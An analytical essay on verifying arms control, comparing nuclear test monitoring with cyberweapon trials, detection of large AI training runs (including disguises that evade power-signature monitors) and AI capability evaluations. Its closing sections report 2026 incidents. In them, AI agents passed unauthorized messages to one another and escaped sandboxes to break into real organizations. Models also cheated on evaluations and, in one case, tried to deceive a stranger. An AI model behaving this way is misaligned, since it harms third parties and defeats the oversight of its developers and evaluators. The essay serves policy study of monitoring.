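Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues (2011) argue in *Steps towards Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* that developers of cyber weapons cannot do all their testing in private, because the weapons are unreliable. A cyber weapon has to break into a system, control it and perhaps spread to others, and it depends on flaws that the owner may fix. The more secretly a state tests such a weapon, the less the test resembles real conditions and the less it predicts real performance. The researchers compare cyber weapons with new aircraft, which often perform poorly at first. They expect states to try their weapons quietly on real targets before a serious attack, which would give monitors a chance to notice.

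*Challenges in Monitoring Cyberarms Compliance* (Rowe, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2011) states that cyber weapons need considerable testing, "preferably against live targets". It gives the example of the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which came before similar attacks on Georgia in 2008.

The attacks on Estonia are a weak example of a weapons test because they had a separate motive, the government's recent removal of a Soviet war memorial. Those who later attacked Georgia may have learned from them, since the attackers in both countries flooded websites with traffic until the sites stopped working. But Rowe and colleagues also cite evidence that private interests in Russia carried out the attacks on Georgia, which makes it harder to see the attacks on Estonia as a state's weapons test.

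Their method for finding trials is more interesting. Criminals usually attack anyone they can make money from, whereas a state chooses targets for political reasons. Monitors could therefore check whether the victims of recent attacks belong to one country or political camp more often than chance would explain. One measure they suggest is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p log2(p/q),

where q is the usual share of attacks on each group of targets and p is the share observed now. D is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a country normally receives 2 percent of the attacks in its region, and one week it receives 20 percent. Then D = 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.02) + 0.8 × log2(0.8/0.98), or about 0.43, which would be worth investigating.

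This works for floods of traffic but not for a quiet, careful trial on a single network, which is the kind of test the argument predicts. If the region normally sees a million attacks a week, 20,000 of them on that country, one more attack there raises the country's share from 2 percent to 2.0001 percent, and D stays practically at zero.

Rowe and colleagues also assumed that states would not try very hard to hide an attack, because they would want political credit for it. Stuxnet and fast16 are evidence against this, since their developers wanted the victims to blame their own equipment, software or designs.

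### Which weapons need a live trial

Whether developers need a live trial depends mainly on how much of the target they can copy. An attack that floods a country's websites with traffic is hard to rehearse on a test range, because the result depends on how internet companies and defenders react. A worm that has to spread through an unfamiliar network may also behave differently outside the laboratory.

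A weapon against a known machine or program has much less need of live trials. Fast16's developers could have installed LS-DYNA on an ordinary computer, run the same simulation with and without the sabotage, and compared the results. Symantec did roughly this in 2026. The developers could have tested the spreading mechanism on a few Windows machines with weak passwords. They would still have had to learn through espionage which versions the victims used.

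A live trial is also hard to recognize because it can look like espionage. In *Resistance Is Not Futile*, a paper for the US Air War College, Rogers (2010) points out that the same tool can copy files from a computer or make it fail, as long as it gives the operator enough access. Some malicious programs are sold as tools for managing office networks. An investigator may work out what an intruder did but not why. An operator who breaks into a power company, looks around and leaves could be spying, testing a way in or preparing an attack, and may not have decided which.

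Cyber weapons tests are no easier to distinguish from crime. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that some sophisticated fraudsters choose their victims carefully. A state could also test a weapon on a target with no political significance, such as a small foreign company that uses the right equipment.

### The attacks on Ukraine's power grid

Two attacks on Ukraine's electricity supply are the best-known possible live tests of cyber weapons. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at several distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers for a few hours. A year later, a second attack cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. The United States has charged Russian military intelligence officers over both attacks.

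Some analysts called the second attack a trial. It did little damage, but the malware, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride, was unusually capable, more so than an hour's blackout required. Its developers had built it from separate modules for several industrial protocols, the languages that grid equipment uses to communicate, so they could adapt it to other countries' grids.

But in 2019 Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, argued that the short blackout was a failed attempt to do much more damage. The hackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before it is damaged, but failed because of mistakes in their code. Russia had an obvious reason to harm Ukraine, so the attack makes sense even if nobody meant it as a test.

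The attackers presumably learned from the operation either way. In April 2022 hackers tried to use a newer version of the malware against a Ukrainian energy company. Defenders had learned too, from an analysis of the first version that researchers published in June 2017. A trial that causes a blackout can reveal a weapon within months, but only after it has harmed someone. Monitoring such events under a treaty would therefore mean monitoring attacks more than tests.

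### What a cyber seismometer could measure

A cyber equivalent of seismology would need a medium that carries signals out of the test site, as rock does. The computers on a closed range emit weak radio signals, but these fade quickly with distance, and shielding can block them.

The internet is the nearest thing to a shared medium, at least for live trials. Rowe and colleagues propose a network of monitors, ideally one at the entrance to each important network in a country. These passive monitors would report over separate encrypted links. The researchers would also add decoy sites to attract attackers and record what they do. A sudden rise in a government's visits to hacker websites might be another clue.

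Monitoring network traffic would be somewhat like monitoring seismic waves, but traffic is much less trustworthy evidence. A hacker can encrypt it, send it through computers in other countries and make it resemble somebody else's, whereas a bomb designer cannot make an explosion produce the shear waves of an earthquake. Most of the monitoring points would also need permission from the governments or companies that own the networks.

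Other proposals focus on things inspectors could measure without looking inside the computers, such as the power supply, cooling, number of maintenance staff and capacity of connections to outside networks. Large changes might show that a state was expanding its cyber forces, but they would not reveal an individual test. Records of who communicates with whom, and how much data they send, could show activity as it happened. Governments would resist sharing these records because they could also expose legitimate secrets.

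People also designed the internet and can redesign it, unlike the Earth's crust. The newer system of internet addresses, IPv6, has enough addresses to give every device its own, so states could agree to mark the machines of their cyber forces. This might help an honest government show that it was not behind an attack, but a government that wanted to hide its role could use an unmarked machine.

### Inspecting the computers

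Inspectors could look for weapons directly. Rowe and colleagues list clues they might find on a developer's disks, such as detailed maps of foreign networks, stolen source code and tools for disguising what a program does. Inspectors would start each computer from their own disc and use a device that prevents writing to the drive, so that the host could be sure they had not planted anything. They could save time by sampling random fragments of files. The researchers had practiced this sort of analysis on more than 2,000 disk images from around the world.

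They compare this with weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, when UN inspectors found airlocks in supposed food factories. But an airlock is large and hard to explain, whereas a developer can move a program to another building on a memory stick, and many of the suspicious tools also help defenders find flaws in their own software.

Rogers notes that a nuclear warhead still works after a rival has inspected it, but a state that learns how a cyber weapon works can often fix the flaw the weapon depends on. A state under inspection therefore has a strong reason to show only old tools, or to classify its good ones as espionage tools that the treaty doesn't cover. The inspecting state might also copy what it saw, which could speed up an arms race. Rogers also asks how anyone could prove that a state had deleted its last copy of a file.

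### Could better technology solve the problem?

According to an article in The National Interest, the history of nuclear monitoring, which looked impossible in the 1940s, gives reason for hope. American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Seismic networks and satellites followed, although early television pictures sent from orbit were too blurred to be useful. The decisive idea, according to the article, was to use sensors to decide where to send inspectors, so that they would not have to search a whole country.

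Erica Borghard and Lonergan are much more pessimistic in their article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Developers can write malicious software almost anywhere, so inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks. No government would allow this, because the inspectors would learn about weaknesses that their own side could exploit.

A state could instead use its national technical means, which would mean hacking into the other side's networks. Borghard and Lonergan warn that, unlike with satellite photography, the other side might discover the intrusion and be unable to tell whether it was a compliance check or preparation for an attack. Monitoring could then cause the kind of crisis that the treaty was supposed to prevent. They also note that a long delay in detecting a violation weakens the threat of punishment. Fast16 is an extreme example, since many of the officials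 responsible would have left office before anyone could hold them to account.

The two articles are partly about different problems. Nuclear explosions produced detectable signals in the 1940s, and a Soviet test was first detected four years after the first bomb. A closed cyber range gives off no comparable signal, so inspectors would not know which building to inspect. Borghard and Lonergan have the better argument on this point.

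Better technology could help outsiders discover cyber weapons sooner once they have left their developers' control. SentinelOne's researchers needed AI to decipher a sample they had failed to decipher for years, and similar tools might find other old weapons in the same collections. States that expect this may use their best weapons more sparingly. But better technology would not help anyone notice a weapon that its developers had tested and never used.

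Some researchers have therefore given up on monitoring the weapons. Helene Pleil and her colleagues in Germany reviewed the literature and interviewed specialists, who saw no chance of verification because it would be too intrusive. Pleil recommends banning certain actions instead of certain tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?*. In 2010, Rogers had similarly suggested an agreement on which targets are acceptable under the existing laws of war. Monitors of such an agreement could start from a damaged power station or hospital, without having to find the range where the attackers had practiced, but they would still have to show who was responsible.

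## What a large AI training run shows to the outside

A nuclear test tries out a finished design, while a training run produces the model. So if outsiders can see any stage of AI development, it may be production rather than testing.

### What changes if production is the visible stage

A training run is harder to skip than a nuclear test. A competent state can build a simple bomb and trust it without testing it, but a developer has to train a model to have one, unless it copies or steals somebody else's weights. A rule on training would also apply at an earlier stage of development than a test ban, because a test ban leaves states free to build more warheads of designs they already trust.

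Missing a violation would do more harm with AI training than with nuclear testing, though. A state that hides one nuclear test learns something about one design and still has to build every warhead. A developer that hides a training run ends up with a file it can copy onto as many machines as it likes, and finding the data center a year later would not remove those copies. Monitors would need to notice the run before it ended.

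The purpose of an AI data center is ambiguous, like that of a uranium enrichment plant, which can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power behind AI, notes that developers may use data centers to experiment on models, train them or deploy them. The 1996 treaty could ban every nuclear explosion, but a treaty on training would probably have to allow most runs, so its monitors would need a way to tell forbidden runs from permitted ones.

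The outside traces of a large training run might mainly help inspectors decide where to go. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what states say about their nuclear activities and to plan its visits, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*.

### How large a run has to be

Analysts often measure data centers in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip. Suppose each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful floating-point operations (FLOP) per second and draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing a run's total FLOP by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days.

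| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chips, for 100 days | Power (MW) | Energy released (kilotons of TNT) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 | 8 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 | 84 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | 200 | 420 |

Even the smallest of these runs releases more energy than a 500-ton explosion, the stated threshold of the IMS. But a bomb releases its energy in about a millionth of a second, while the run releases it as heat over 100 days. That is roughly the rate at which 320 American homes use electricity, and no satellite would pick it out.

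The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. A developer who got twice as much useful work out of each chip would need half as many. Using a smaller site for longer soon becomes impractical for the biggest runs, since a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about five and a half years at 10 megawatts.

The largest sites make a training run very short. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Tennessee, led Epoch AI's ranking in September 2026 with about 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken Colossus 2 with 1,037 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

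A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore need only about a fifth of Colossus 2 for 100 days. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in China at 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which implies that Colossus 2 matches about 1.2 million H100s. At the assumed speed, all of Colossus 2 could complete the run in about 12 days. By Epoch AI's count, the record capacity of a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the time available to detect a run of a given size is shrinking.

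### Chips, buildings and grid connections

A developer's order for chips is usually the earliest trace, and suppliers are best placed to see it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that three firms make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Customs officers and banks may also notice a large order. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports that far exceed what a region's declared data centers could use.

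Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That is still about seven times as many as the largest run in the table needs, although a developer would have to bring them together or link them. The smallest run would need only one chip in every 70,000.

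Purchase records show that someone has the means to train a model, and often who, but not where the chips are or what they are used for. Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers.

Construction is the trace most visible to satellites, and it starts long before any training. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says its researchers look for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Free, low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put up walls, and sharper commercial images can show the number of fans on each cooling unit. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly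 cleared land, and recognized the buildings from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

In the United States, outsiders can check their estimates against public documents, since backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit. Six separate estimates for the Abilene site ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building. Permits are harder to find in some other countries, but outsiders can still make estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 170 megawatts of power and the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, based on satellite images, company disclosures and the chips available to Huawei. Epoch AI had lowered these estimates from 184 megawatts and 89,000 H100s just before publishing them, according to its *AI data centers updates*.

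Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A site it estimates at 200 megawatts would most likely have between about 140 and 280 megawatts. Errors of that size hardly matter for finding a data center, but they would matter for enforcing a precise limit.

The catalog is also incomplete. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the catalog covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of 15 percent, but they used an earlier edition and counted chips instead of capacity. Most of what is missing is probably not secret, since Epoch AI concentrates on the United States and on sites of about 100 megawatts or more.

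The local utility learns about a large site when the owner asks for a grid connection. Epoch AI's sources on Colossus 2 include an update from the Memphis utility about power requests. Such a request shows only that the owner expects to use a lot of electricity, which could instead be for a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

This trace may weaken, because developers of the largest proposed AI campuses intend to build and run their own off-grid power supply, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). A private plant would keep the site out of the utility's records, but its gas turbines or similar equipment would be visible in satellite images, and in the United States turbines also need air quality permits. Epoch AI also finds that almost every site gets a grid connection eventually.

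### Power, heat and network traffic

Once a site is running, its electricity meter shows how much power it draws. The utility can read the meter, but a foreign government would need permission or a spy. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's FLOP from the energy it uses, but caution that this may catch only large violations.

How much computing a site gets from its power depends on its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for the computing capacity of one H100, whereas Colossus 2 should need about 0.84 when complete. The same amount of power could therefore support two and a half times as much computing at Colossus 2 as at Horinger.

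Steady electricity use does not distinguish AI from other users either. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is probably too low. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some of which draw hundreds of megawatts. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 megawatts raises the estimate to between 10,000 and 30,000 data centers, and at that size supermarkets and cold stores use electricity in much the same way.

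Nearly all of the electricity a data center uses becomes heat that has to be removed, so cooling equipment is a good guide to the size of a site. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these dimensions, Epoch AI's model estimates a cooling capacity of 210 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the building implies. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about that much cooling capacity.

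Small sites don't have such distinctive equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above roughly 5 to 10 megawatts, and owners of smaller sites tend to use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's program for recognizing data centers in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below it. Under the table's assumptions, 10 megawatts is enough for a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Wasil and colleagues put the largest models of 2024 at around 10²⁵ FLOP, so a similar run could now fit in a building that Clymer's program would probably miss. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit in about three 12-meter containers.

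The ten-megawatt detection threshold is tentative, because it comes from one analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can presumably detect smaller sites. Some big sites are also hard to judge. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips, yet they have no obvious fans outside. An owner who tried to hide a site could make detection harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden site with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

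Thermal cameras can show whether a finished building is in use. SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, flew a drone over a 50-megawatt building in Vineland with all its cooling equipment in place and found it uniformly cold (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*). Even if the building had been warm, the camera could not have shown what the chips were computing. Drones also need access to the airspace, which a suspicious government would refuse.

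The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, but this traffic stays on the site's internal network. An intelligence agency that tapped the site's outside connections would see occasional transfers, such as downloads of data, and the owner could avoid even these by cutting the training network off from the internet.

A lack of outside traffic would not prove much either. Text uses so little bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart propose limiting connections enough to block large-scale training while still letting a chatbot answer its users. Microphones, vibration sensors and radio receivers could pick up other signs of a working data center, but somebody would have to place them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

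### A data center and the run inside it

Every trace described so far is evidence of a data center. Finding a data center shows only where a banned event could happen, whereas seismologists who detect a nuclear explosion have found the banned event itself. Similarly, finding a cyber range doesn't reveal what somebody tested there.

The company that owns a data center is often not the one using it. Epoch AI's sources list Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2 from June 2026, although the site belongs to SpaceXAI. Several companies may share a site, or one company may train several models there while also serving customers. Epoch AI says it sometimes does not know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even when its analysis of the site is otherwise perfect.

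A developer could therefore break a limit on training by using part of a known data center rather than a secret one. It would not need to order more chips or construct another building, and if the new run replaced other work, the site's power draw might barely change.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two separate problems for monitors, accounting for the use of known data centers and checking that nobody has hidden ones. The paper describes satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, which include sensors inside the data center and human sources. Unlike the physical traces, an employee or a spy can identify a particular run, but nobody can calculate the chance that such a person exists and will talk.

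### Telling training from other work

Training, serving users and scientific computing can all use the same chips, and all turn electricity into heat, but the timing of their power use differs. During training, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate how to change the weights, and then share their results so that every copy of the model stays the same. They draw more power while calculating than while sharing. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second.

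A model serving users has no such regular cycle, because people send requests at irregular times and the software keeps adding new ones to the work in progress. Scientific simulations often advance in regular steps, so they may look more like training.

A utility's ordinary billing data would not show a one-second cycle in power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that to detect training, a meter for a whole site would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averaging, the detection rate fell to about a third.

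Finding the cycle is difficult because its speed drifts as chips heat up or connections slow down. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. A computer divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the strongest path through the frames, subtracting points whenever the path jumps to another frequency. The score is

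V = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L₃₆ − J) / 36,

where each L is the natural logarithm of the chosen frequency's strength divided by the typical strength in that frame, and J is the number of frequency steps the path moves in total. The alarm threshold was about 0.91. A perfectly steady cycle would therefore have to be about two and a half times as strong as the typical frequency to set off the alarm. In one simulated example, a site serving users scored 0.73.

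When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. That rate would produce about three false alarms a day at each site, so the researchers combined the results from a whole day, which cut the rate to about 0.1 percent. Of the eight disguises they tried, the most effective hid a run in up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but a day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of runs disguised this way. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

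All these rates come from simulated data. The researchers based the training part of their simulation on published measurements, but they designed the serving part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Other regular work could set off the alarm, including some ways of serving users and permitted training below a treaty's limit. The results justify an experiment at a real data center, which the researchers are planning, but are not yet evidence that the method works there.

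Researchers have taken measurements on real chips, but from much closer. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that a chip's work would be difficult to classify by its power use if a determined state was trying to hide that work. Experiments in 2026 have been more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He also summarizes two other 2026 studies, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari.

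| Study | What it measured | Best result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48 to 88% against one disguise, until a second test restored it to at least 98% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chips' own readings, on nine types | 98% accuracy | 43% against the hardest disguise |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of training periods flagged | Needs an honest recording of the permitted work |
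| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole site, simulated | At least 96% of runs detected | No data from a real site |

Kimpson's monitor learns from a recording of permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so nobody has to anticipate each disguise. It detected all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. But if the recording leaves out some kind of permitted work, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly when that work takes place. And if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and miss it later.

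His monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate, separate probes on 145,000 chips would produce more than 16,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to monitor a small sample of the chips or combine many signals before acting.

Measuring the current is a form of cooperative monitoring, because the verifier has to get into the building and open the server, and the method starts with a recording on the operator's own hardware. Kimpson says a verifier can measure the current "externally, without the operator's cooperation", but this is true only in the sense that the probe sits outside the chip.

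Research on network patterns is less advanced. Baker and colleagues propose taps that would copy the data passing between chips, so that a secure computer could compare it with the work the operator declared. They list both the taps and the analysis as open research problems. Traffic between neighboring chips is weak evidence of training on its own, because developers often also spread a large model over several chips to serve users. The exchange of results across thousands of chips should be more distinctive, but that traffic stays inside the building.

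A training run's power swings may sometimes reach the grid. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, power falls by about 30 percent each time the chips share their results. A 200-megawatt site that behaved this way would lower and raise its demand by roughly 50 megawatts every second. Grid operators already treat such swings as an engineering problem. A sensor elsewhere on the same grid might be able to detect them, which would make them AI's closest equivalent to the seismic waves from a nuclear test, but none of these studies tested this. A site with its own power plant might not pass the swings on to the public grid, and other operators may smooth them out simply to protect the grid.

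## What AI capability evaluations show to the outside

A capability evaluation is the closest AI counterpart of a weapons test, because the developer already has a trained model and wants to find out what it can do. But an evaluation takes far less computing than training, and its results are data that the evaluators can keep to themselves. It is therefore much closer to a cyber range test than to a nuclear explosion in how much it reveals to outsiders.

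### How an evaluation runs

The evaluators choose a set of tasks and decide what counts as success. They put the model in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer where it can run programs without affecting anything outside. The model issues a command, uses the result to choose the next one, and continues until it solves the task or runs out of time or money. A program usually checks the answer, and the evaluators then calculate how often the model succeeded.

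Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one such evaluation in detail. Models try to prove or disprove 68 mathematical statements that were unsettled when the researchers made the list in August 2026. Each model gets mathematical software, an offline library of 476,000 papers, and up to $300 and 72 hours per statement. The model and a proof checker run in separate sealed environments without network access. The evaluation produces a score and a transcript of the model's reasoning and the code it ran. Epoch AI has published its scores and some of the proofs, but a developer that wanted to hide its results could delete both the score and the transcript.

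A score is also harder to interpret than the yield of a bomb, and even people with the full transcripts can misjudge a model. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), success shows that a model can do at least that much. Failure proves much less, since the model might have succeeded with a bigger budget or better tools. Models can also reach the right answer by cheating. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

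A developer can also skip the evaluation. A model works whether or not anyone has measured its abilities, and people can learn a lot about it just by using it.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI built a cyber range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

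Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to complete all 32 steps on the range. It completed 22 on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The range has no defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them.

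The table combines that report with two later ones, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

| Model | Developer | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | Anthropic | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in a later report |
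| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Anthropic | 6 of 10 |

Ten attempts per version are too few for a precise comparison. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would have six or more of the nine successes about 18 percent of the time. But the newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. It was probably better, although both versions had the same name.

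Outsiders know these results because AISI published them. No foreign sensor could have recorded a model completing the 32nd step or a stronger version arriving under an old name.

Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. It found that GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded this trend. At the February rate, the best models would be able to complete tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months. A government that learned of a result half a year late would know little about what its rival's newest models could do.

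### How much computing an evaluation takes

The FrontierMath Erdős evaluation is expensive for such a test but cheap compared with training. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in a benchmark run that cost roughly $20,000. The researchers then made many more attempts with larger budgets and brought the total to five problems, for over $220,000.

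If the full $220,000 went to renting H100 chips at $2 an hour, it would buy 110,000 chip-hours. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs more than 3,000 times as much, or 348 million chip-hours, which is about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. The $20,000 benchmark run would buy 10,000 chip-hours. Spread over three days, that would use about 140 chips and draw 0.2 megawatts, as much as 160 American homes. Both sums probably bought less computing than this, because the price of using a model also covers the developer's other costs.

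Ten attempts at The Last Ones take even less computation. They use at most a billion tokens in total, and a model performs roughly two operations per token for each weight it uses. Developers rarely publish the size of their best models, but one that used 200 billion weights would need about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. This is less than a millionth of the computation used in the same training run, so the attempts would still take far less than training even if the model used many times more weights.

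Outside observers can't identify an evaluation from the timing of power use either, because a model under evaluation answers requests much as it does for customers. In a data center that serves millions of people, a few hundred extra sessions would not stand out from normal traffic. A developer could also run the evaluation on a rack of servers in an office building.

### Testing during training

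In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training software changes the model's weights so that successful behavior becomes more likely. Models learning to use computers practice in sandboxes much like those used for evaluations. The main difference is that training uses the score to change the model, while an evaluation only records it.

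The developer therefore gets test results as a by-product of training. If a model solves 10 percent of its hacking exercises in the first week and 60 percent in the fourth, the developer can see without a separate test that it has become better at hacking. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent, because producing plutonium does not show whether a warhead will work. A ban on dangerous evaluations would achieve little if developers could keep training models on the same tasks.

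Monitors who detected the training run would still not know whether the model was practicing chemistry, programming or breaking into networks.

Dangerous behavior can also appear before any formal evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes training runs in May and June 2026 in which agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) found unauthorized ways to leave messages for one another. The first message dates from May 12. Two weeks later, an agent reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed.

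### The accidents of 2026

Several AI models reached real computer systems in 2026 while they were supposed to be working on exercises.

| What happened | When | Who noticed | When it became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI models in training reached the internet | From May 26 | An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May | August 26 |
| OpenAI models under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on July 19 | July 16, with the source unknown; OpenAI named itself on July 21 |
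| Anthropic models under evaluation broke into the systems of three organizations | From April | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 | July 30 |
| Models that AISI was evaluating took unauthorized action against real people and organizations | July 25 to 28 | AISI's security team, on July 28 | August 4 |

The Hugging Face case came closest to an outsider detecting an AI evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI system had carried out the break-in from start to finish. Hugging Face had detected the break-in but could not identify its source or tell it apart from an ordinary crime. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company did not know which model was responsible, or even whether the attackers had used a commercial service or a downloaded model.

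On July 20, OpenAI connected the break-in to its own evaluation, and it disclosed this the next day (OpenAI, 2026). Outsiders then learned that it had been testing a model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of its strongest models at the time. OpenAI later said this model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release. Outside evaluators who test models only before release would never have received it. The break-in also showed that the models could attack real systems, which success on an undefended range cannot prove.

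Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organizations the company managed to reach had detected the activity. In one incident, a public software registry's security system caught a harmful file that the model had uploaded and automatically removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic later had to tell the registry about the incident.

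*Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) also reports that Anthropic found the incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 old evaluation runs. The break-in that Hugging Face detected therefore led indirectly to the discovery of three others, which had gone unnoticed until the review.

AISI's evaluators had given the models internet access to make the tests realistic. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the runs within about an hour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive a stranger, who became suspicious and refused to cooperate. AISI found no evidence of real harm. RANE's *AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity*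 (2026) dates AISI's publication to August 4, a week after the discovery.

### Whether accidents can serve as a signature

These accidents left traces that people outside the test site could record, so they were signatures in a loose sense. But monitoring requires signals that the monitored activity produces reliably, and the accident rates differed widely.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried the same independent risk, a developer that made 1,000 runs would have a 4 percent chance of causing at least one break-in. In AISI's runs, which had open internet access, 8 percent included unauthorized actions, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. The difference probably reflects the test setup more than the models' capabilities, so a very capable model in a well-sealed sandbox might cause no accidents.

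The accidents also became known late, though much sooner than fast16 did. Outsiders learned of the Hugging Face break-in within a week and of its source about five days later. The earliest Anthropic incident stayed unknown for at least three months. Without the two companies' disclosures, people might still consider the Hugging Face break-in an unsolved crime, and the victims Anthropic contacted might still not know about the incidents that affected them.

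Such accidents should become rarer in careful organizations. OpenAI says it is building more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and monitoring its models more closely. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and its evaluators will have to justify giving a model internet access. By October 1, AISI had made some of its security changes and was still working on others.

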